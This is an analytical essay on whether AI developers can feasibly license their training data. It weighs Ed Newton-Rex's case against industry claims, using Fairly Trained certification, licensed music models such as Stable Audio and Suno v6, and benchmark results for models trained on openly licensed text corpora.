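# Ed Newton-Rex's argument that AI companies can license their training data

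## What Newton-Rex claims, and the claim he is answering

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or music on request, learn from large collections of existing work. Much of that work is under copyright, and many developers have copied it from the web without permission. Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer who has spent more than a decade building such models, argues that developers could ask for permission and pay. He says that neither the technology nor the market for creative work prevents this, and that companies go without licences because they prefer to. Many developers and investors, and more recently an Indian government committee and an Indian court, hold that collecting permissions on the scale a modern language model needs is impossible or ruinously expensive.

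In 2010 Newton-Rex founded Jukedeck, one of the first AI music start-ups, which TikTok's owner, ByteDance, later bought. According to his biography at King's College London, he ran ByteDance's AI music laboratory, then TikTok's product work in Europe, and then the audio team at Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned from Stability in November 2023 over its position that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use. In 2024 he founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies developers who do not train that way. He also publishes choral music, so he has experience both as an AI developer and as a copyright holder, and he has a personal interest in the copyright holders' side of the licensing deals he recommends.

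Training data is the text, images, audio or video that a model learns from. Developers count text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, and a large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT) learns from trillions of them. A training licence is a rights holder's permission to copy works for training, usually in return for payment. Works in the public domain need no licence, because copyright in them has expired or never applied. Openly licensed works are still under copyright, but their owners let anyone reuse them on stated terms. "Permitted data" here means all works that are licensed, openly licensed or in the public domain.

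Fair use is the US copyright exception that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on how much the copying harms the market for the work. Whether it covers training is a separate question from whether licensing is practical, but a company that expects to win on fair use has little reason to find out whether licensing would work.

### The claim that it cannot be done

The best-known version comes from OpenAI. In 2023 a House of Lords committee studying language models asked the company what options there were for building them without copyrighted data. OpenAI replied in *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers blog posts, photographs, forum posts and scraps of code as well as books. It added that training only on public domain books and drawings more than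 a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that meet people's needs today.

A licensed novel is still copyrighted material, so in that sentence OpenAI was ruling out only a model made entirely from the public domain, which is not what Newton-Rex proposes. The same answer lists information licensed from third parties among the company's three main sources of training data. OpenAI came closer to contradicting him in comments to the US Copyright Office, which began a public inquiry into AI in August 2023. It wrote that the scale and diversity of the internet make "licensing every copyrightable work contained therein effectively impossible", a line that appears in the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

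Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, gave the same inquiry the most complete argument. In *Comments of a16z* (2023), the firm wrote that language models learn from "something approaching the entire corpus of the written word". It argued that much of this is social media threads and customer reviews, which nobody can reasonably license. It called the willingness of large rights owners to strike deals "irrelevant" because such deals would cover only a small part of what a model needs.

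The firm also did not think that a central body could collect the money. Nobody can identify the owner of a very large share of web text, and the Copyright Office already struggled to route royalties under a music law covering about 25 million works, whereas AI training would involve billions. The firm said that any payment above a negligible amount would cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". It did not show its working, but paying ten dollars a year for each of two billion works would come to $20 billion, which is within that range. The argument is not quite consistent, because the firm calls direct licensing impossible but also says that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to afford it while start-ups could not.

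Meta told the inquiry that no market could ever let developers license "all of the data their models need". It also said there was no evidence that licensed or public domain data could produce a state-of-the-art model "capable of competing with available alternatives". According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Meta conceded that the answer would depend on the facts, including whether the model makes text or something else.

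The firmest denial that licensing is possible came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after music publishers sued it for training on song lyrics. Anthropic (2024) told the court that it could not gather enough text through negotiated licences "at any price", and that if training required licences, "today's general-purpose AI tools simply could not exist". Computer Weekly's *GenAI tools 'could not exist' if firms are made to pay copyright* reports that in earlier comments to the Copyright Office, Anthropic said it expected difficulty setting a royalty that would be meaningful to individual creators without making the models uneconomical to develop.

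The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group which has no models to sell, has made a similar argument. In an essay that Techdirt republished as *AI And Copyright*, it argued that there is no feasible way to identify all the rights holders behind billions of works, "let alone execute deals with each of them". It feared that a licensing rule would leave AI development to the few companies rich enough to comply.

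In December 2025 an Indian government committee took the same view of the negotiations but still proposed that developers pay. White (2026) reports in *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy* that the committee's working paper stresses the impossibility of clearing rights at any scale. The committee rejected both a free exception for developers and voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It proposed a mandatory blanket licence, under which rights holders would be paid but could not refuse permission. So even if Newton-Rex is wrong about negotiating licences, developers may still be able to pay. The proposal remains unfinished. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had yet to prepare one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's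 AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

The Delhi High Court has since considered the cost of licensing in *ANI v. OpenAI*, a news company's case against the maker of ChatGPT. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) identifies the decision as the first in India on AI training. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. The order is interim (Hindustan Times, *No news content for AI-training without licences*, 2026), and a final decision could differ.

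### His reply

Newton-Rex disputed the claim that licensing training data is impossible in *How AI Models Steal Creative Work* (2024), a talk he gave in San Francisco that October. He did so again before a House of Lords committee on 2 December 2025, where he said most bluntly who he thinks is to blame (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Together, the talk and testimony give an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

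1. Companies already train models entirely on permitted data. He calls this the strongest evidence he has, and cites the licensed music model that his own team released at Stability and the 18 companies that Fairly Trained had certified by then.
2. Enough permitted data exists. A developer can license from media companies, buy more through data marketplaces, add public domain collections such as Common Corpus, and extend the whole with synthetic data, which is material that another AI model has produced.
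3. Rights holders are willing to sell, and the parties can agree terms in many ways. He told the Lords that the publisher HarperCollins had licensed books at $5,000 each, while his team at Stability licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company for a share of revenue. Developers who ask what the mechanism should be, he said, ought to hire people who have worked in licensing, because "it is a solved problem".
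4. So the obstacle is will. He sees "no technical limitation to licensing" and "a huge lack of volition on the part of AI companies".

Other witnesses that day supported his point that rights holders are willing to license their work. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, which manages rights for visual artists, said that 84% of 1,000 artists surveyed would license their work for training if paid. When the society approached companies that make image generators, many said they would wait to see what the government did about copyright.

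Newton-Rex rules out technology, supply and contract terms as obstacles to licensing, and concludes by elimination that companies lack the will. This works only if his list of obstacles is complete, but it omits the cost of the licences and the quality of the resulting model. A company that could license its data but would end up with a worse product, or with an equal product at a cost its rivals don't bear, is unwilling in one sense, but urging it to license won't remove the reason. Newton-Rex partly concedes this when he tells the committee that investors have turned away companies for licensing.

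He therefore also needs the claim, which he makes near the end of the 2024 talk, that a company that licenses its data will end up with models "just as capable, just as powerful". He acknowledges that "licensing is hard work" and will slow the company down in the short term. He said much the same at a forum in Washington in 2025, where, according to Publishers Weekly, he acknowledged that licensing puts "some kind of extra burden" on developers.

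This is his boldest claim and his least supported. In the 2024 talk, he doesn't compare a licensed model with an unlicensed one. He had been more careful in his comments to the Copyright Office, where he granted that developers still need a very large amount of text to train the best language models, though he doubted that this would always be so. The two positions are compatible if a very large amount of permitted text exists, so his argument, at least for language models, depends mostly on there being enough.

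### What "feasible" can mean

The two sides may mean any of four things when they call licensing feasible or infeasible: that a developer can or cannot build a model at all from permitted data, arrange the contracts, afford the licenses, or produce a model that competes with rivals trained on whatever their makers could scrape.

Almost nobody disputes that a company can build some kind of AI model without training on copyrighted work it hasn't licensed. OpenAI concedes this with the phrase "interesting experiment", and one certified model is enough to prove it. The certified companies are therefore evidence against most of Newton-Rex's serious opponents only if their models are also good.

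Anthropic argued that the licensing contracts could not be made "at any price", meaning that more money would not help, because no company could reach enough owners to cover billions of texts. Newton-Rex's examples of flexible terms do not quite answer this argument. They show that a willing buyer and seller can agree on a price once they have found each other, but they do little to show how a company could find the person who wrote an anonymous product review.

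Newton-Rex has two replies to the objection about cost. The first is that payments to each creator may be small, but that is true of many licensing markets, and creators still want the money. The second is that the companies that license all their training data are mostly small start-ups, which often share revenue instead of paying large fees in advance. If he is right about the start-ups, the fear that only very large companies could afford to comply looks overstated, at least for the kinds of model those start-ups make.

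Competing is the hardest test, and it is the one Meta chose. The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes licensing data for a music model that makes "rudimentary jingles" from licensing data for a leading language model that can compete on tests of advanced reasoning. In May 2025, it concluded that voluntary licensing may be workable in some contexts, such as popular music and stock photography, but that the market's growth did not by itself show that licensing was feasible at scale for all AI training.

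A second ambiguity is how much a developer has to license. The industry's statements refer to *every* copyrightable work, *all* of the data, or the *entire* corpus, while Newton-Rex and his allies talk about licensing enough data. The Authors Guild (2025), which represents American writers, calls it "simply false that licensing is too hard". It says licences are readily available for the books and journalism that AI companies need, but does not say the same about forum posts.

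Andreessen Horowitz's estimate of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year assumes paying for everything. Pritt (2025), a critic of Meta answering questions from the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, wrote that Meta had at one point discussed a licensing budget of $200 million, half of it for books. Even the low end of the investors' estimate is at least fifty times larger, and it recurs every year. The two figures are prices for different purchases, so neither refutes the other.

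Even if no AI company can license everything, one might still be able to license enough to train a competitive model. The industry's counterargument is that models need diverse data. Anthropic told the court that a general-purpose model cannot respond sensibly about rap music, cheesecake recipes or physics equations unless it has been trained on examples of each. If a competitive model needs some of every kind of writing, and nobody sells certain kinds, then companies may not be able to license enough. How much this limits licensing is an empirical question. A model needs examples of casual writing, for instance, but it does not obviously need every example on the web, and openly licensed or commissioned text might work instead.

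Anthropic's dispute with the music publishers shows how easily the two sides end up arguing about different questions. The publishers, who routinely license lyrics, sued over 500 songs. Anthropic agreed that it could "of course" do business with them, but said that it could not license the billions of texts behind Claude. A publisher will think the company has admitted that the songs were available to license, while an engineer will think the songs are irrelevant because they are a minuscule fraction of the data. Both are right, but neither has asked how much worse Claude would have been if Anthropic had licensed what it could and left out the rest.

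## Music and other models trained only on licensed work

Newton-Rex's first premise is that companies already train models entirely on permitted data. One example is a model he built, Stable Audio, which Stability AI released in September 2023 while he ran its audio team. Music Business Worldwide described it as turning a user's text cues into an audio track. Stability says on the Stable Audio website that it trained the first two versions only on music from AudioSparx, a music library that also sells stock audio. Newton-Rex later described the AudioSparx deal, which covered 800,000 songs, to the House of Lords.

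Sifted reported that Stability paid AudioSparx a share of revenue. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, 800,000 works would have cost $4 billion. A song is not worth the same as a book to a developer, but the sum shows why a young company would prefer to share revenue. If few people paid for Stable Audio, Stability would owe little, and AudioSparx would bear much of the loss.

Finding music to license was also quick. Newton-Rex told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Stability hired a consultant for one afternoon to list the music datasets it could probably get.

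Stable Audio shows that a company can build a working music generator from one supplier's catalogue, though not that the result was as good as a generator trained on everything its makers could copy. Stability has since signed more data deals "to improve audio outputs", which suggests that AudioSparx's music alone had limits. Even so, the company says it trained all four of its 2026 models exclusively on fully licensed material, according to Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet*.

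Stability trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on scraped images. Newton-Rex told the Lords that an outside group, LAION, had compiled the 5 billion images by following links in a huge scrape of the web. Stability's use of both licensed music and scraped images fits his view that licensing is a choice. But the image collection had about 6,000 times as many items as the AudioSparx catalogue, and Stability could hardly have licensed that many from one supplier in one deal.

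### What Fairly Trained certifies

After Newton-Rex resigned, people kept asking him which companies trained in the way he recommended. He set up Fairly Trained's certificate to answer them. As Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* sets out, every piece of training data must belong to one of four groups:

- data that someone with the necessary rights has supplied for training under a contract
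- works under a suitable open licence
- works in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer owns outright

The same rule covers any outside model the developer builds on and any model that generates the developer's synthetic data. Otherwise a developer could have an unlicensed model produce a million songs, train a new model on them, and call the new model licensed.

A developer that relies on fair use cannot get Fairly Trained's certificate, because Fairly Trained treats such reliance as a sign that rights holders have not consented. This applies even if a court rules that the developer's use was fair.

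To apply for Fairly Trained's certificate, a developer answers written questions about its data and its internal checks. It pays a submission fee and then between $500 and $6,000 a year, depending on its revenue. Fairly Trained reviews the certificate annually, but nobody inspects the developer's systems. "A lot of this is trust-based right now," Newton-Rex said in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*. He thought trust was adequate because companies that train without permission are "pretty open about it".

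That defence has weakened. He told the Lords in 2025 that companies keep their training data private mostly because they fear lawsuits. A company willing to hide its sources from a court might also hide them on a form, particularly if customers start to insist on the certificate.

Fairly Trained launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies. It added five in March, according to its announcement *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*, and Newton-Rex put the total at 18 in his talk that October. The present number is unclear because an undated list from Fairly Trained names 13 companies but leaves out several it is known to have certified.

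Of the first 14 companies, 11 make music or other sound. The others are Voicemod, which alters and generates voices; KL3M, the first certified language model; and Bria, an Israeli company that generates images. Bria says it trains only on pictures licensed from suppliers such as Getty Images. It had recently raised $24 million when Scientific American wrote about it.

The 18 certificates do not show that 18 products were built entirely from licensed work. Frostbite Orckings, a virtual metal band, trains its AI on material that its own team members created, so it did not need permission from anyone else. Two companies that joined in August 2024, Jen and Kits AI, hold certificates only for particular models. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that one product often combines several models with different training data. An image generator, for example, may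 use one model to interpret the user's words and another to draw the picture. Companies with this narrower certificate must tell users which parts it does not cover.

### The opt-out in his own example

Stable Audio is an awkward example for Newton-Rex because AudioSparx's artists did not each consent to the deal with Stability. Their work could be used for training unless they opted out, which about 10% did. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex (2024) called such opt-out schemes "hugely unfair" and ineffective, and cited AudioSparx's 10% as evidence.

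One of Newton-Rex's two main objections to opt-outs is that owners cannot control copies of their work. Most opt-outs rely on a file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner tells automated visitors what they may collect. The file has no effect on copies that appear on other people's sites. Labels attached to the work itself do not help much, because many services remove them when someone uploads a file. Newton-Rex gives his own choral music as an example. A choir buys his score, records it and broadcasts the recording without contacting him, so he never gets a chance to opt that recording out.

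His other reason is that most people miss the chance to refuse. He cites a 2024 study by Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. Only 16% of the 100 most visited sites it served blocked AI crawlers, and only about 3% of the top million did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said developers must ask permission. Newton-Rex concludes that people do not know they can refuse. The comparison is loose, because website owners and songwriters are different groups, and some sites may have let the crawlers in so that AI search engines could find them.

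The AudioSparx figure is better evidence because everyone it covers had a choice about the same deal, but it can also be read another way. Most visual artists in a survey by Reema Selhi's society were willing to license their work for a fee. The AudioSparx deal brought in money, and if the library passed it on, many of the 90% who stayed in may have been content to do so. Because they stayed in by not responding, it is impossible to tell how many agreed and how many never opened the email.

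His first objection hardly applies to Stable Audio, because Stability received its music from AudioSparx under a contract, and an artist who opted out could keep those files out of the training data. The second applies directly, as Newton-Rex has more or less said. In December 2025 he told the Lords that he had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company where he worked, and that fewer than 10% of people had used it. He said that the rest had missed the email or were unsure what it meant, and that the company could officially say they had given permission, "but that is not really what they have said at all". He did not name the company, but his job at Stability and the similar percentage suggest he meant the AudioSparx deal.

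By Newton-Rex's later standard, Stability had a licence for the music but not the consent of every artist who made it. Stability could offer a limited defence, because he accepted in *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable* that an opt-out can sometimes make sense when people get "a clear, meaningful chance" to use it. An email about one named deal is closer to that than a robots.txt file is. But he went on to say that training harms the people whose work is used, and that opt-in consent is the only reasonable way forward.

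Fairly Trained is less strict than its founder. It counts a licence from a record label or stock library as consent, and its *FAQs* leave open whether each creator must agree and whether an opt-out is enough.

The opt-out is part of what made 800,000 songs so easy to get. People who ignore emails about opting out will also ignore invitations to opt in. If only one artist in ten had opted in, and those artists had catalogues of average size, Stability would have had about 80,000 songs. Stable Audio is therefore good evidence that a developer can license music from a company that represents many artists, but much weaker evidence that it can get consent from artists one by one.

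### The record labels' deals

In June 2024, the three biggest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate complete songs. The labels alleged that both start-ups had trained their models on the labels' recordings without permission.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. The two agreed to launch a subscription service in 2026 with AI trained on licensed music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Within a day, Universal also announced a partnership with Stability, according to Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November. Udio has since signed deals with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt.

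In *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, Newton-Rex welcomed the first of these deals. He wrote that people in AI had called paying for training unrealistic, and that the deal was "yet more evidence" that it was realistic. He was pleased that artists would have to opt in, and that generated songs would stay on Udio's platform instead of flooding streaming services.

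Udio immediately stopped users from downloading their songs, which led to a backlash and an apparent exodus, according to *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* (2025), an Associated Press story in the Lethbridge Herald. Even if a licensed model is as capable as an unlicensed one, as Newton-Rex claims, it may come with conditions that make the product worse for users.

Suno provides the best evidence so far of how capable models trained on licensed music can be. On 9 September 2026 it launched a new family of models, v6, and retired its old ones. Suno had trained the old models on tens of millions of songs, including copyrighted works, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on music licensed from its partners, together with data about its users' preferences. The partners are Warner,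 the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG* (2026) reports that they receive a portion of Suno's revenue and that the training included nothing from Universal or Sony.

Suno calls v6 its best model yet. Jack Brody, the company's product chief, was asked how it could have improved without two of the three largest catalogues. He said that much of what makes these models better is "actually not the data", and credited research, design and tuning. If he is right, a music developer does not need every catalogue, as Newton-Rex has argued.

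But v6 also benefited from the models it replaced. Suno produces two versions of each song a user asks for and records which one the user prefers. Before September, both versions came from the old models. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) adds that Suno carried over technical lessons from those models. Suno had also built its business with them, and by February 2026 it was taking in more than $300 million a year in recurring revenue. So v6 shows that an established company can switch to licensed music, but it doesn't show whether a company that had licensed from the start would have got this far.

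Warner decided which music to hand over for training, without each artist opting in. It promised to ask artists before Suno's AI uses their voice or likeness, and to give songwriters control over remixes of their songs, but Complete Music Update reports that it will not seek creators' consent in any other case. Newton-Rex's praise for Udio's artist opt-in does not apply to this arrangement.

Most of the other products had not yet launched in September. In a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, wrote about forthcoming services from Udio, Stability, Spotify and the start-up Klay. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno over its earlier models, and the music company Reservoir sued Suno in October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over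 songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026).

### Who can afford to license

Newton-Rex told the Lords that he had seen more demand for licences in music than in any other field. One reason is that record labels are "famously litigious, often successfully so". Music start-ups also expect to need the industry sooner or later, and they tend to employ people who know and care about music, which he says is unusual in companies that generate text, images or video. The threat of lawsuits best fits the history of Suno and Udio, since both signed with major labels only after those labels had sued them.

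Newton-Rex points to small start-ups that license all their training data in response to the fear that only the richest companies could afford to. The certified companies support his point, since they include small companies that pay for licences. But small companies' share of the list partly reflects whom he asked, as he said in 2024 that he had deliberately approached them first because they move faster.

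Licensing through a revenue share still costs a start-up part of every sale, while a rival that scrapes its data keeps the whole amount. The owner of a valuable catalogue may also want more than a percentage of an unknown company's future income. AudioSparx accepted such a deal, but it is a production music library, and a major label with famous recordings has more to lose.

Newton-Rex told the Lords that one investor had asked a company that licensed its data, "How are you going to compete with the companies that don't?" A founder who is willing to license can still struggle to raise money, and without it a start-up cannot pay for engineers or computing power.

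Some investors think differently. Bria raised its $24 million while licensing the images it trained on, and investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, after it promised to move to licensed models. By then, however, Suno already had customers and needed to settle several lawsuits, so licensing had become a way to protect its business.

The investors' question would matter much less if every competitor had to license its training data. Newton-Rex's argument is therefore stronger when he asks governments to enforce permission requirements than when he blames individual companies for lacking the will to license.

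### Why text may be harder

Music companies have spent decades working out who owns each song and who should be paid for it, as NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes. The system is imperfect, as the US Copyright Office's trouble with royalties showed, and a song and its recording can have different owners. Still, a developer can sign one contract with Warner or Merlin and receive files from many artists, while nobody holds a comparable catalogue of forum posts and product reviews.

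Licensing is harder when works are difficult to trace, as images are. Selhi told the Lords that the same picture may appear on a book's cover, inside the book and in a visitor's photograph of a gallery wall. Because her society could not tell where developers had found their images, it had not yet joined a planned British collective licence for AI training, which would cover many owners' works at once.

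A music generator only has to produce convincing music, so it also needs far less data than a general-purpose language model, which has to answer questions about subjects such as chemistry and tax law. If the average AudioSparx track lasts three minutes, the whole catalogue comes to about 40,000 hours of sound, and that was enough for a product people could use. Brody's remark that data matters less than design may be true of songs, where the test is whether listeners like the result, but tuning a language model to its users' tastes cannot make up for facts missing from its training data.

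## Whether there is enough permitted text for a language model

Newton-Rex's second premise, that enough permitted data exists, is weakest for text. In early 2024 he told Scientific American that he knew of no large language model that could get Fairly Trained's certificate, and that nobody had "even come close" to releasing one. He blamed a race for funding and developers' feeling that they could get away with scraping. On 20 March, Fairly Trained announced that it had certified a language model, KL3M. It said there was "no fundamental reason" why developers of such models could not respect creators' rights, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model*.

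KL3M comes from 273 Ventures, a legal technology start-up founded by Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito. They trained it on about 350 billion tokens from sources such as US government documents and old legal filings, according to VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024). A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. KL3M's two versions had 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the smaller one runs on a MacBook Air.

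Law firms used KL3M, which 273 Ventures advertised for drafting invoices, contract clauses and financial filings. Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models* quoted Katz as saying that the company's legal dataset "can't write you a sonnet like GPT-4", but he was later surprised by how well KL3M handled other subjects. A non-profit, the ALEA Institute, now maintains the model. Its *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* (2024) recommends KL3M mainly as a base for further training, because the model is small and had little training in following instructions.

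The institute also gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. The score is 2 on legal text, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and 18 on Wikipedia. Any model would show some of that difference, because contracts are more repetitive than encyclopaedia articles, but KL3M is plainly a specialist. It shows that permitted text can produce a useful language model, but not that it can produce one that answers questions on any subject.

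### How developers build a permitted collection

Two broader collections, Common Corpus and the Common Pile, come closer to what a general-purpose model needs. Newton-Rex cited Common Corpus, from the French start-up PleIAs, in his 2024 talk as a dataset of 500 billion words. The non-profit research group EleutherAI released the Common Pile with partners in 2025.

Developers start by looking for sources in which one legal rule covers many documents. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes how the KL3M team examined hundreds of sources and kept 16. The team asked whether each source was free of copyright from the start, as US federal documents are, or had since entered the public domain. If it was still under copyright, they asked whether its licence allowed a developer to train a model and sell it. These rules led to some odd substitutions, such as the 1910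 edition of Black's Law Dictionary in place of a current one.

Teams disagree about what an open licence allows. Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who adapts an article to credit its authors and release the result on the same terms. Bommarito and colleagues leave Wikipedia out because nobody can reliably trace a model's answer back to particular articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told them that a general notice to customers would not be enough. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), on a mainly Dutch collection, also excludes text with a same-terms condition. Common Corpus and the Common Pile accept such text. The amount of permitted text therefore depends partly on how strictly a developer reads the licences.

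The next step is to remove works with the wrong label. People often repost copyrighted material under an open licence that they had no right to grant. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this "license laundering" in *The Common Pile v0.1*, and they kept only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons notices. They then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover one photograph and not the article around it. Public domain works can be even harder to check. Their status varies by country, and *The Common Pile v0.1* warns that often "there is no definitive proof".

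Common Corpus is less strict. It includes papers found through OpenAlex, a research catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence information is unreliable. Bommarito and colleagues say that even a cursory look at Common Corpus turns up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restricted work. They are promoting a rival collection, but the complaint about OpenAlex is consistent with their claim.

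Developers then filter out duplicates, bad scans, toxic passages and personal details. Filtering cut the Common Pile from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mostly by discarding computer code. The team's figures work out to about four bytes per token, so the remaining text is roughly 460 billion tokens. To train a model on a trillion tokens, the team used many of its better sources six times. It used only a quarter of the patents, which are plentiful but don't read much like ordinary prose.

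Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) count just under 2 trillion tokens in the Common Corpus dataset, or 1.1 trillion words, about twice the figure Newton-Rex gave. A little under half of the text is in English.

| Part of Common Corpus | Main contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886 |
| Open Government | Laws, court cases, patents, financial filings | 407 |
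| Open Code | Computer programs | 283 |
| Open Science | Research papers | 281 |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, video transcripts, question-and-answer sites | 73 |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written as sentences | 68 |

Less than 4% of Common Corpus comes from the web, where most developers get most of their text. Langlais and colleagues say that the corpus is large enough only for small models. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model almost matched Google's similar-sized Gemma 3 on a test of grammar. It scored 53% to Gemma's 59% on choosing the right ending for a short story, a test where guessing would score 50%.

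### What the Comma models could do

In the main experiment so far, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on the Common Pile. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. For reference, they also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens.

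| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Exam questions (%) | Everyday scenes (%) | Programming (%) | Average of 11 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT | 1 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Comma 2T | 2 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
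| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

On average, Comma 1T narrowly beat all five rivals, and Comma 2T came second of four. This helps Newton-Rex's case, because Meta had said there was no evidence that licensed or public domain data could produce a competitive model. Comma 2T might have done better with more text, since the team repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens.

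The Comma models fell well behind on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. Kandpal and colleagues point to research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that a general-purpose model needs examples of every kind of writing. The Common Pile does have some informal text, including technical questions and answers, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, and 65,640 pages from a recipe site, but it has much less writing by people about their own lives.

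The rival models differed from Comma in more than their data, so the team also trained identical small models on several collections. The model trained on the Common Pile scored 40.8% on average, compared with 43.7% for the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web scrape. The models trained on Common Corpus and KL3M's data scored 37.6% and 36.2%.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, with about ten times as much training. Common Corpus came last of the nine collections they tested, and the Common Pile's text again trailed the best web collections. MixtureVitae, a newer collection of mainly openly licensed and public domain text, came close to FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. But almost all of the gains that brought it close came on two tests where practice with instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine tests,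 it averaged 59% to FineWeb-Edu's 64%. *MixtureVitae* (2025) also reports that the best unlicensed collections remain ahead.

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone does not predict how well a collection performs, because how the text is selected and mixed also matters. Developers limited to permitted text may therefore be able to close some of the gap by selecting and mixing that text better, without finding more.

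### How far "just as capable" holds

Newton-Rex's claim that licensed models will be "just as capable" holds up reasonably well for small models compared with 2023 models of similar size and equal training budget, but not for the best models built so far. Given ten attempts at each of a set of short programming exercises, Comma 1T solved about a third of them, while Qwen3 8B solved nearly all. Qwen3 8B is a small model from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 can often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

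This gap does not show how much a model loses by training only on permitted text, because Qwen3 learned from 18 to 36 times as many tokens as the Comma models. The team of academics and non-profits that trained Comma could not have matched Alibaba's spending. But even a richer team would soon run out of text if it used only these collections. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. By 2025, according to Langlais and colleagues, the leading open models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion. To reach 36 trillion, a developer would have to train on Common Corpus 18 times, or on the filtered Common Pile nearly 80 times, and a model learns less from each repetition.

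*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a smaller successor to Comma with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. In the paper's tests, it did better than other open models of its size but worse than the original Comma models.

None of these projects bought any text, whereas Newton-Rex's plan begins with licences from media companies, so the projects' results are a minimum for what a developer could achieve with permission. If a typical book has 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, a million books would supply 130 billion tokens. That is more than a quarter of the filtered Common Pile but only about 1% of the 14 trillion training tokens at the low end for leading open models. A million modern books might well improve a model more than the same amount of text from patents, but a developer would also need very large amounts of licensed web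 text or synthetic data to reach the volume those models use.

### Avoiding licences is not the same as buying them

The ALEA Institute believes that KL3M's training text was entirely in the US public domain. If so, 273 Ventures earned a "Licensed Model" certificate without needing a licence. More than half of Common Corpus is in the public domain, and nearly all the rest is under open licences that cost nothing.

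These collections are good evidence that a developer can train a language model without infringing copyright, but not that a licensing market works, because nobody had to find an owner, agree a price or distribute the money. The Common Pile sensibly left out sources whose licences its makers could not be confident about, but Anthropic's complaint was that a developer cannot negotiate for enough of the text left out.

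It is also unclear whether an open licence counts as the opt-in Newton-Rex wants from creators. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training, although most such licences cover media and formats "now known or hereafter devised". Someone who openly licensed a blog in 2012, for example, gave broad permission without deciding whether language models could train on it.

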